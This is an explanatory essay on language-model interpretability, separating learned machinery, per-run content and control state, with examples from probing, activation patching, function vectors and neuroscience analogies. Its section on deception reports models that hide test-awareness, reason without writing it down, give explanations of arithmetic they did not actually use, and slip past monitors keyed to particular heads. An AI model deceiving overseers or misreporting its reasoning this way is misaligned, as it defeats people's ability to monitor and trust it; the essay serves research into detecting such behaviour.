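# Interpreting a model's general reasoning machinery or its particular thoughts

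## What a language model computes, and what there is to interpret

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which take in text and predict how it continues. A researcher who looks inside one can study the general mechanisms that do the same job whatever the text is about, or the particular contents that those mechanisms are handling at that moment. A short text makes the difference concrete:

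> The key is in the red box. The coin is in the blue box. The coin is in the…

A capable model continues with "blue". "Coin" and "blue" are contents, or thoughts in everyday language, because they are what this particular computation is about. The procedure that finds the place attached to an item is machinery, and it can run on new contents if a passport and a drawer replace the coin and the blue box. "Thought" here means only a functional state of a computation that stands for something and affects what comes next, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

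### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96. At the end, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a paragraph, it repeatedly adds one token to the text and runs again.

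A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same in every run, while the model computes new activations for each input. The weights contain nothing about this coin or this blue box, so whatever the model represents about them exists only in the activations.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so a late layer can use what an early layer added.

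Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Without them, the vector at the final "the" could reflect only the word "the", and the model would have no way to bring in the coin. Each head does two calculations. The first gives every position up to the current one a score, and the scores add up to one:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ ( xᵢᵀ A xⱼ / √d )

Here xᵢ is the residual stream vector at the current position, xⱼ is the vector at the position the head might read from, A is a matrix of weights and d is the size of the head. The softmax function turns raw scores into positive shares of one. The second calculation determines what the head takes from those positions and adds to the current one:

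outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ B xⱼ

B is another matrix of weights. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the scores, and the output-value (OV) circuit sets what moves. In the coin text, a head at the last position might place nearly all of its score on "blue" and carry the colour forward. Real models spread this work over many heads. For a similar puzzle about objects in boxes, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists forty heads in the model LLaMA-7B that attend to the right object and copy it, while other heads supply the position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports three signals that link an item to its box.

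Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it copies are completely separable. Each involves both machinery and content. The two matrices are weights, which belong to the machinery, while the scores and the copied vector are activations, which belong to one run. The scores are easier to inspect because anyone can plot and read them, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out. The copied vector is a dense list of numbers, and there is no reason for any one number to match something a human can name. So a researcher can quickly see that the last position draws on the word "blue", but it is much harder to see whether it takes the colour from there or the word's place in the order of boxes.

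Between the attention steps come feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Leaving out some detail, such a layer computes

Σᵤ g( x · kᵤ ) vᵤ

For each neuron u, the vector kᵤ is a pattern to match against the residual stream, and vᵤ is what the neuron adds to the stream when it finds a match. The function g determines how strongly the neuron adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare this to looking up a memory by its key. For example, when a text is about Michael Jordan, layers of this kind can add the idea of sport and then of basketball, though neither word has appeared. These layers have been hard to analyze for years. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the toy models they studied and called this a major weakness of their work, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026),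 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still describe them as difficult to interpret.

Every component adds its result to the same stream, so the final score for "blue" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward layers. Researchers can therefore start by calculating how much each component directly raised the score for "blue" relative to "red".

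### Four meanings of "how the model works"

The phrase can refer to the architecture, meaning the design choices engineers made, such as the number of layers, the residual stream, and the division into heads. People know this part completely because they wrote it down. But it explains very little about the coin, since the same architecture produces gibberish before training.

What a language model computes can refer to the mechanisms that the model learned. For example, nobody programmed its procedure for finding the place associated with an item. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the fact that models learn their capabilities, rather than having them designed in, as the starting point of the field.

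It can also refer to the knowledge stored in the weights. If the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of…", the answer "Paris" has to come from training, because the text does not contain it. The remaining meaning is the contents of a single run. A model can't learn from training which box this coin is in, so that answer has to come from the run itself.

The weights hold both learned mechanisms and stored knowledge, mixed together, so someone with a full copy of the weights still can't read either one directly. Stored knowledge also becomes content when the model retrieves it during a run, so once the model has looked up Paris, some activation stands for Paris just as another stands for blue. People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings. For example, the claim that a model "is only multiplying matrices" is true of the architecture but leaves open which procedures the matrices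 carry out.

### The researcher's tools

Researchers describe what a model represents in terms of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a property or concept, so a vector pointing further along the "blue" direction represents blue more strongly. Single neurons would be easier to work with, but they seldom match single concepts. For example, the same neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) find wide support for the idea that features are directions, but also at least one clear exception, since some models lay out the days of the week in a circle.

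Features can suggest what a state represents, but they cannot show by themselves that the model divides things up the same way. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a simple example. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from as few of them as possible. If the dictionary has room for four entries, the autoencoder will learn one for each combination, because it can then rebuild each activation from one entry instead of two. The dictionary describes the activations accurately but doesn't show that the model uses colour separately from shape. The post calls such entries "features of the activations" as opposed to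 "features of the model". The thought experiment shows that this error is possible, but not how often it happens.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. For the coin text, it would include the heads that locate the coin's box and the heads that copy its colour. A circuit can explain how the model reaches an answer in the cases researchers tested, but the same parts may not do the same job on other texts. That uncertainty is the most important weakness in any claim to have found general machinery. The circuits Bereska and Gavves survey mostly cover narrow tasks, such as comparing two numbers in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

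A researcher uses a probe to look for one chosen property in a model's activations, such as the colour of the coin's box. They record activations from many runs, label each run with the correct colour, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new runs, the activations contain the information, but this does not show that the model uses it. For example, at the last position of the coin text, a probe might well recover the colour of the *key's* box, which is not the answer. A complicated probe may even compute the property from information that the model never combines.

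A failed probe can also mislead researchers if they trained it to detect the wrong concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, simple probes at first could not recover which squares held black pieces and which held white, so the model seemed to store the board in a more complicated form. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained a simple probe to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and it succeeded.

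Researchers have to change a state to learn what it does. In activation patching, they replace part of one run's activations with those of another run. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, the researcher runs the model on a text about the Colosseum and saves the activations, then runs it on a matching text about the Eiffel Tower. The researcher then repeats the Eiffel Tower run with a single saved Colosseum activation inserted. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that activation was sufficient to change it. Patching from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run instead tests whether the activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results, because when either of two activations could produce the answer alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

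Patching gives much better evidence than a probe does about what information a model uses, but it can also mislead. A researcher often replaces only a few directions within an activation, hoping to change one feature and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that such a patch can change the answer as expected by activating a dormant pathway, which leads the researcher to credit the wrong directions.

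### Why people who look for deception care

Can researchers study a model's machinery and its contents separately? If they can understand only one of them well, which would better help them detect a model that deceives people or pursues a goal nobody intended?

A deceptive model could write a reassuring answer, designed to hide the deception, while its activations represent that answer as false. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has helped people monitor them, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a question about the contents of one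 run.

Researchers can already investigate that question without a map of the machinery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they did not need to work out which heads and layers produced that belief.

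Results like these have led large research teams away from the older goal of explaining the whole mechanism. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later.

The Apollo Research post argues against relying on activations alone. It says that features with no clean causal link to a model's behavior may mislead even someone who only wants to monitor the model. It suggests studying the weights as well, since they "are the model". One reader commented that you can know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The objection seems right, so there is a limit to what we can learn from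 the machinery alone. But readings of the contents still need checking. If a tool reports that a model represents its own answer as false, someone has to confirm that the report is true and that the state had something to do with the answer.

Goals are harder to detect in a model's activations than lies. A lie happens in a particular run, so there is a definite set of activations to search. A goal might shape what a model does across thousands of runs but be explicitly represented in few of them, or it might stay unused in the weights until the right situation comes up. Someone who reads only the contents of the runs they have could miss it.

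## Where the line between machinery and content falls

An interpreter is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions one at a time. The same Python interpreter can run a payroll system and a chess game. An engineer who understood every line of the interpreter would know how it adds two numbers and looks up a variable, but would not know which program was running or whether the payroll system was paying someone who doesn't exist. To find that out, the engineer would have to look at what was in memory.

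A model's machinery is the set of learned mechanisms that do the same job in many different contexts. Content is what the activations represent in one run. The machinery is like the interpreter that runs a program, and the activations are like the program's memory.

An outside observer can easily mistake a system's content for its machinery. Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a sealed box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order flips after a certain longer pattern. Someone could learn to predict this perfectly and still know nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words instead, the pattern would disappear, even though the wiring would be the same.

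### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a better-known distinction, which doesn't correspond to the one between machinery and content. Marr held that people need three levels of description for any system that processes information: the goal of the computation, the representations and algorithm that achieve it, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register as an example. Its goal is addition. It might represent numbers as decimal numerals and add them starting with the rightmost digits, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The physical parts could be mechanical or silicon.

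Someone might expect machinery to belong to one of these levels and content to another. But a researcher can describe both at every level, as with the text about the coin in the blue box:

| Marr's level | Machinery | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Give the place of whichever item the text asks about | The coin is in the blue box |
| Representation and algorithm | Find the earlier mention of the item and copy the place that goes with it | A code for "blue", or for "second box" |
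| Implementation | The weights of certain attention heads | The numbers in the residual stream at certain positions |

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw a distinction close to the one between machinery and content. Semantic interpretation studies what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation studies the operations it performs on those representations. They place both on Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one, so a claim to have explained a model's deception "at the algorithmic level" leaves unclear which was studied. He et al. list questions that belong at that level, including what algorithm produces the deceptive behaviour and how the model represents the true state of the world. A researcher could answer either one without the other.

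Researchers can read every number in the bottom row exactly, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that this is not the same as understanding the system.

### Pylyshyn's test

*Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 1980) separates a mind's functional architecture from the particular representations and algorithms it uses on specific occasions. The architecture is the mind's fixed capacities, meaning the basic operations it has available and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. Pylyshyn proposed testing which facts about a mind come from its architecture by changing what someone believes or wants. If their behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal, it didn't come from the architecture alone.

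Harnad (2000), in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates this with the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky. People who know that it stays the same size still see it as bigger, so knowledge can't affect whatever produces the illusion. By contrast, most people get the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, wrong at first but can eventually reason their way to the right answer.

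The test can also overturn an accepted result. In a well-known experiment, people memorised a map and then imagined it. They took longer to "see" a place on it when it was farther from the last one. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of space. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going off at one place on the map while another came on elsewhere, and distance no longer affected how long they took. The original delay seems to have occurred because people thought their task was to imagine scanning a real picture, and they knew that scanning a greater distance takes longer.

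Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of a 1984 book, Pylyshyn admits that such criteria can show that a researcher needs to break a function down further, but can't show that the analysis has gone far enough. A behaviour might stay the same through every change of belief anyone has tried, then change with the next one.

For a language model, the closest thing to a new belief or goal is a new prompt. The test works well on claims about what a part of the model does. If an attention head copies names under one instruction and ignores them under another, then "copies names" doesn't describe its fixed function. Applying the test to the weights would be pointless, because prompts never change them.

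### Three tests for a part of a model

Three questions help to decide whether a part of a model, such as a group of attention heads, is machinery:

- **Reuse:** Does it do the same job in different tasks?
- **Swapped content:** Does it keep working in the same way when the items change?
- **Selective damage:** Does removing it harm that job and leave other jobs alone?

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that bear on all three. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-70B a list and asked it to pick out, say, the fruit. In the middle layers, they found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits. A head scores each earlier position by matching the key there against a query at the current position. The researchers saved these heads' queries from a run that asked for a fruit and inserted them into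 a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit from the new list 86% of the time.

The heads kept working when the content, list format or language changed, and the success rate stayed near 80% with seven wrong items in the list. Heads identified in tests with objects worked almost as well for picking out people by profession (84%), but less well for nationality (50%) and hardly ever for rhyming words (4%). So what they do is something like "find the item with this meaning", which is narrower than "find the item that fits".

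To test how much the model relies on these heads, Sharma and colleagues stopped 79 of them from bringing in any useful information. Accuracy at picking one item fell from 100% to 22.5%. It was still 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads. But when they repeated the procedure for counting, using the heads their search had found for that task, accuracy fell only to about 90%, so the model must have some other way to count.

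The damage test is the easiest to misread. A part can do a job and still seem unnecessary because other parts take over when it is damaged, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues had to patch many heads together. A part can also seem specialized for a task when it isn't. In a microprocessor, a single transistor can be essential to one video game and not to others, although no engineer designed a transistor for that game. It makes more sense to say how far a part passes each test, and on which tasks, than to classify it as machinery in general.

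### A landmark and a task

He et al. give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept that a feature can stand for. An active direction like this is content, even though the model's ability to produce it is stored in the weights. It could be active in texts about tourism, engineering or films, which looks like reuse, but although it stands for the same thing in all of them, the model might be doing something different with it each time. If the text turns to the Eiffel Tower, another direction replaces it while the same mechanisms keep running.

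Researchers can swap content of this kind. Anthropic's interpretability team described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers. When the team replaced the features for small size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the sentence used.

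A direction that represents a task to perform is much harder to place. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in GPT-J, an open model with 448 attention heads. They used prompts that show a task through examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, and end with a new word for the model to complete. For each head, they calculated the average output ā over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any task, and measured how much one head's average output would help:

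effect of head = P( right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā ) − P( right answer | shuffled prompt )

They picked the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. Adding up those heads' average outputs for a single task gives what they call a function vector:

v = Σ ā, summed over the ten heads

Next, they added the vector to the residual stream while GPT-J processed a single word with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words the model got right when given examples. With Llama 2 70B, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 68% with it.

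Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a task rather than carrying it out. The best evidence is that adding the vector in late layers has little effect, as we'd expect if later layers have to carry out the task. The antonym vector also holds more than a list of likely answers. It points towards words such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy", and when the researchers built a substitute that matched only its top hundred words, accuracy fell from 48% to 5%. But a similar substitute for the vector that finds a country's capital kept most of the effect, so some function vectors may be closer to a list of answers than others.

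The ten heads look like machinery, since the same ones serve many tasks. The vector is an activation and changes with the task, so it doesn't look like machinery. But it doesn't fit the definition of content very well either, because it represents what to do with the word and stays the same whether the word is "hot" or "tall".

### Control state

A third category, control state, solves this problem. It is the setting that the machinery takes during one run, such as which item it is looking up or which rule it is applying. Like content, it consists of activations and changes from run to run. In the coin text, it includes the fact that the model is looking for the coin's box and not the key's.

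A researcher who divided a model into only machinery and content could understand both and still not know what the model was doing. For example, if the features for "small" are active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model may be about to write "large", "little" or "petit", and its machinery can produce all three. Anthropic's team showed that the output depends on settings that can be changed separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the sentence. When they replaced the features that detect the language, it gave the antonym in a different language.

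A weakness of these results is that the researchers had to push the synonym features to six times their normal strength, which suggests that the features they found are only part of what determines the operation. But other groups have also separated language from meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes changing a model's output language through a small set of features in the final layers, and reports that all languages shared much of the rest of the circuit. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language by accident, distinguishes a process that maintains the intended language from one that represents the meaning.

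The same concept can be control state in one place and content in another. In Llama's filter heads, "fruit" in the query is the criterion for selecting items, while "fruit" in the key for "apple" is a property of an item in the list. Sharma and colleagues inserted a query for fruit and then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. Queries taken from lists that contained no fruit still worked 80% of the time, so the query couldn't just have been carrying the answer.

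Control state can be brief and hard to find. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), effective function vectors tend to appear only at key positions, such as the colon just before the answer. Control state also isn't all carried by the same heads. In the filter experiments, the heads that carry function vectors had almost no influence on which items Llama chose.

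This matters for deception because an honest model and a lying one might represent the same fact and differ only in the setting that determines whether they report it, so a tool that found only the fact couldn't tell them apart. He and colleagues list the intention to deceive as something a model might represent, alongside the true state of the world. Propositional interpretability, which David Chalmers proposed, aims to recover attitudes such as belief and desire together with what they are about, so it would need to find both the fact and the setting.

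### Trained habits and written procedures

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia but not for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Anthropic's team suspects that the model learned about many separate kinds of harm in its original training, and that fine-tuning (further training to change how a model behaves) then connected these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. The team found very few refusal features when it built its feature dictionary from ordinary training text alone. This is only weak evidence, since a dictionary built from text with few refusals might miss such features even if the model had them.

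If this account is right, a general habit of refusing is machinery. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, the team found several dozen features that consistently influenced the refusals and did not depend on one particular danger. What the model represents about the current request, such as "this would make a toxic gas", is content. A habit can be in the weights without being general machinery. For example, if fine-tuning taught a model to respond strangely to one secret phrase and nothing else, that habit would fail the reuse test.

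A procedure that a model writes in its chain of thought is content, since it consists of words in a particular text, but it can also act as a program. If the model writes "add the ones, then carry", it can follow that line in later steps, much as an interpreter executes an instruction in memory. Changing the line could change what the model does next without changing the weights, so by Pylyshyn's test the written procedure isn't architecture.

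However, a model can write down a procedure that it never used. When Anthropic's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95 and explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its activations showed that one pathway estimated the sum to be near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and the model combined the two results. In a different problem, the team found that the model did take the square root that it had written down. Pylyshyn warns that people who think aloud may also rationalise afterwards. A researcher has to check whether later steps depend on the written procedure before treating it as an explanation of the answer.

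### How content becomes machinery

What counts as machinery depends partly on the level of description. The Python interpreter is a program that runs on a processor, but it is also the machine that runs a payroll system written in Python. Pylyshyn similarly argues that when one machine emulates another, the emulated machine's basic operations are the ones that directly run the program.

The line can also move over time. Programmers move it on purpose with partial evaluation, which specialises a general program to an input that they know in advance. Suppose an interpreter takes a program p and an input x. If p will always be the same, they can produce a new program with p built in:

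run_p( x ) = run( p, x ) for every x

A simpler example is a function that raises x to the power n by reading n and multiplying in a loop. If n is always 3, a programmer can replace the loop with x · x · x. The answers don't change, but the number 3 is no longer stored anywhere in memory.

Training might do something similar to a model, although it doesn't guarantee the same output for every input. A model prompted to "refuse harmful requests" has to get that instruction from the text on every run. If developers fine-tune it until it refuses without the instruction, it may no longer need to represent the rule at all. The rule would then exist only in how the weights connect representations of harm to refusals.

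Some evidence suggests that practice turns calculations into stored machinery. Pylyshyn allows that people may acquire some of their fixed capacities through practice. Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and one of its features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anthropic's team found this feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation, where the model had to add a volume number to a founding date to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same stored step in many tasks, though the step handles only one pair of digits. Practised tasks also seem to bypass the shared workspace that researchers have found inside language models. None of this evidence shows a model converting an explicit rule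 into weights step by step, which would be the most direct test.

Even within a single run, a model can turn control state into content. In the filter experiments, the question usually came after the list. When Sharma and colleagues put the question first, inserting a new query into the filter heads had almost no effect. Llama could check each item as it read it and mark the ones that matched, so it relied less on a search at the end. To confirm this, the researchers planted the mark on an item that fitted neither the original request nor the inserted one, and the model chose that item. Queries taken from these runs still worked about 40% of the time in prompts with the question last, so the heads carried some trace of the request. But a monitor used to identify what Llama was looking for by checking whether those heads controlled its answer would often fail when the user asked the question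 before giving the list.

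## What neuroscience and computer reverse engineering have shown

The methods of neuroscience are hard to test because the brain has no blueprint to check their results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried several of these methods on a machine that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1975 chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

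The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and traced how the transistors connect, much as neuroscientists map a connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system. They could then simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as behaviours of one animal. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can yet do with the neurons of any brain.

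### The Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same to the chip, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

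(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the second row belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use. They look like parts for Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, and would pass the test of selective damage if a researcher counted each game as a separate job. Suppose Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts while it starts up. A transistor needed only for subtraction would then look like a Donkey Kong transistor until someone tried a fourth game that also subtracts.

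The result therefore revealed little about the chip's design. To find out that a transistor belongs to a subtraction circuit, a researcher has to know which operation failed, and this test showed only that a game didn't start. The test revealed even less about the game, because the rules of Donkey Kong are in a program that the chip reads from memory. Someone could learn those rules by reading the program without knowing what any transistor does.

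Recording the transistors also produced results that looked meaningful. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning which stimuli make it fire most. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they show was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The transistors were probably more active at some stages of the game than at others, and the colours on the screen differed between those stages.

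They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent was very bad at predicting how often many of them would switch together. Real neurons show the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the group. Some neuroscientists have hoped that this pattern would reveal how neurons interact, but transistors also produce it, even though they interact in a very simple way.

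The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were a by-product of the computation. A test for influence between regions correctly found, among other things, that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those findings were true but much less useful than what an engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the right circuit and stores the result.

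### What would have worked

Jonas and Kording suggest several improvements. Researchers could have controlled exactly which instruction the chip was executing, so that damaging a transistor affected one operation instead of a whole game. They could have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them. They could also have used methods that look for parts within parts, or compared several processors.

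Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how someone might reverse engineer a chip from the bottom up. They would set the voltages on a single transistor and measure the output, then do the same with a handful of transistors until they recognised logic gates, and then with a circuit the size of an adder. The wiring diagram would show how the pieces fit together. This method depends on setting a circuit to a chosen state, which none of the original analyses involved. It also depends on finding the right pieces, and Benster notes that we don't know whether the brain divides up so neatly.

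Language model researchers can do most of this. They can use activation patching to set the state of part of a model, and they can write prompts that call for one operation. Sharma and colleagues did both when they found the heads that pick an item out of a list. They could change the list and the request separately, whereas each of Jonas and Kording's games was a fixed mixture of many operations.

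Some neuroscientists think the chip was the wrong test. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). On a chip, the software is separate from the hardware, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes whenever the brain learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. In the same article, Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, largely agreed with Jonas and Kording. He said researchers can tell which brain areas handle which functions, but not how the brain computes.

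A language model resembles the chip in some ways and the brain in others. The same weights can run on any prompt, as the same chip can run any game. But the weights mix procedures with knowledge, so nobody can remove the software the way they can remove a game cartridge. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are better than a chip for testing the tools of neuroscience. Their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Researchers also don't know in advance how the networks work, so they can't steer an analysis towards the answer they expect. They have to test their explanation by predicting the result of a new experiment and then running it.

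In such tests, a unit's tuning has been a poor guide to its function. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how Lindsay's team found units in an image network that responded only to certain objects but had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify things. Lindsay's review cites other networks in which strongly tuned units were associated with worse performance.

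Disabling parts of trained networks has been more informative than disabling parts of the chip. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units harmed only its recognition of faces, and disabling others harmed only its recognition of objects, while damage to an early layer harmed both equally. When the team trained a network to classify food as well, it also developed separate units for food. This surprised them because nobody had found an area for food in the brain, though other teams have since found one. The difference from the chip makes sense because Dobs's network learned by practising these tasks, so its parts could specialise in them, whereas the chip's engineers did not design it with Donkey Kong in mind.

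### Looking for a hash table in memory

Jonas and Kording already knew what an adder was, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment theorist, has proposed a thought experiment about someone who lacks the idea they need. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. They can watch its memory change but can't use the screen or keyboard. The computer is running a program that uses a hash table, which the explorer has never heard of.

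A hash table stores items so that a program can find them again without searching through everything. The program turns each item's name into a number, which determines the slot where the item goes. In a toy version with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, the program could add up the positions of the letters in the alphabet, add a number s that it picks at random when it starts, and keep the remainder after dividing by eight:

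slot = ( sum of letter positions + s ) mod 8

The letters of "coin" and "key" both add up to 41, so if s is 0, both belong in slot 1. This is called a collision, and a simple way to handle it is to put the second item in the next free slot. If the program stores the coin's colour first, "blue" goes in slot 1 and the key's "red" goes in slot 2. If it stores the key's colour first, the colours swap slots. If s is 3 the next time the program starts, the colours go in slots 4 and 5.

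The explorer sees only colours appearing in places that seem unrelated to the items. They could record the memory for years, find many correlations and even train a program to predict its next state, and still not know what a hash table is. Benson-Tilsen thinks someone who understood hash tables could rebuild one, use the idea in a different program and teach it to another person.

Benson-Tilsen claims that a missing concept blocks the explorer much more than missing data does. The explorer would do better to program computers to do something useful than to look harder at the memory, because anyone who does enough programming will eventually need something like a hash table and invent it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people similarly lack the main ideas for describing how thinking works, and that they are more likely to find them by examining and experimenting with their own thinking than by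 recording neurons.

This may apply even to language models, whose weights and activations anyone with a copy can read. Benson-Tilsen allows for full access to the memory and processor and still expects the explorer to struggle. Some evidence supports this. The researchers who first probed the Othello model had access to all its activations but lacked the idea of "my pieces" and "your pieces". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a field with unmatched access to its subject but little agreement on its basic concepts.

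But the explorer in the story can only watch, while people who study models can also run experiments, which can suggest concepts as well as test them. If the explorer could restart the alien computer with s fixed and store one item at a time, they would soon notice that the same name always goes to the same slot, whatever its colour. They would then have most of the idea of a hash table without having written a useful program of their own. Anthropic's team likewise traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and found a method that the model's own explanation didn't mention. Benson-Tilsen seems right that access isn't enough, but the thought experiment understates how much an experimenter can learn by intervening.

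The explorer may want to know how the table works or only what is in it. If s were always 0 and the program always stored the coin first, they could learn that slot 1 holds the colour of the coin's box without knowing why, given enough examples with the right answers. This method would fail if s changed every time. A probe trained on some texts can work on others partly because a language model's weights don't change between runs. The probe could still fail if the model stored an item differently in different contexts, and the researcher would then have to understand more of the machinery.

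### A mapped worm and a decoded story

Neuroscientists have long tried to explain behaviour from the machinery that produces it. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986, so if a wiring diagram were enough to explain an animal, this worm would be the first animal people understood.

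Forty years later, researchers can explain parts of what the worm does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that simulations combining the worm's wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. But they call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds to its inputs or how chemicals that spread through the nervous system change its behaviour. When researchers measured how signals travel through the worm, they found that the signals didn't follow the paths the anatomy predicts.

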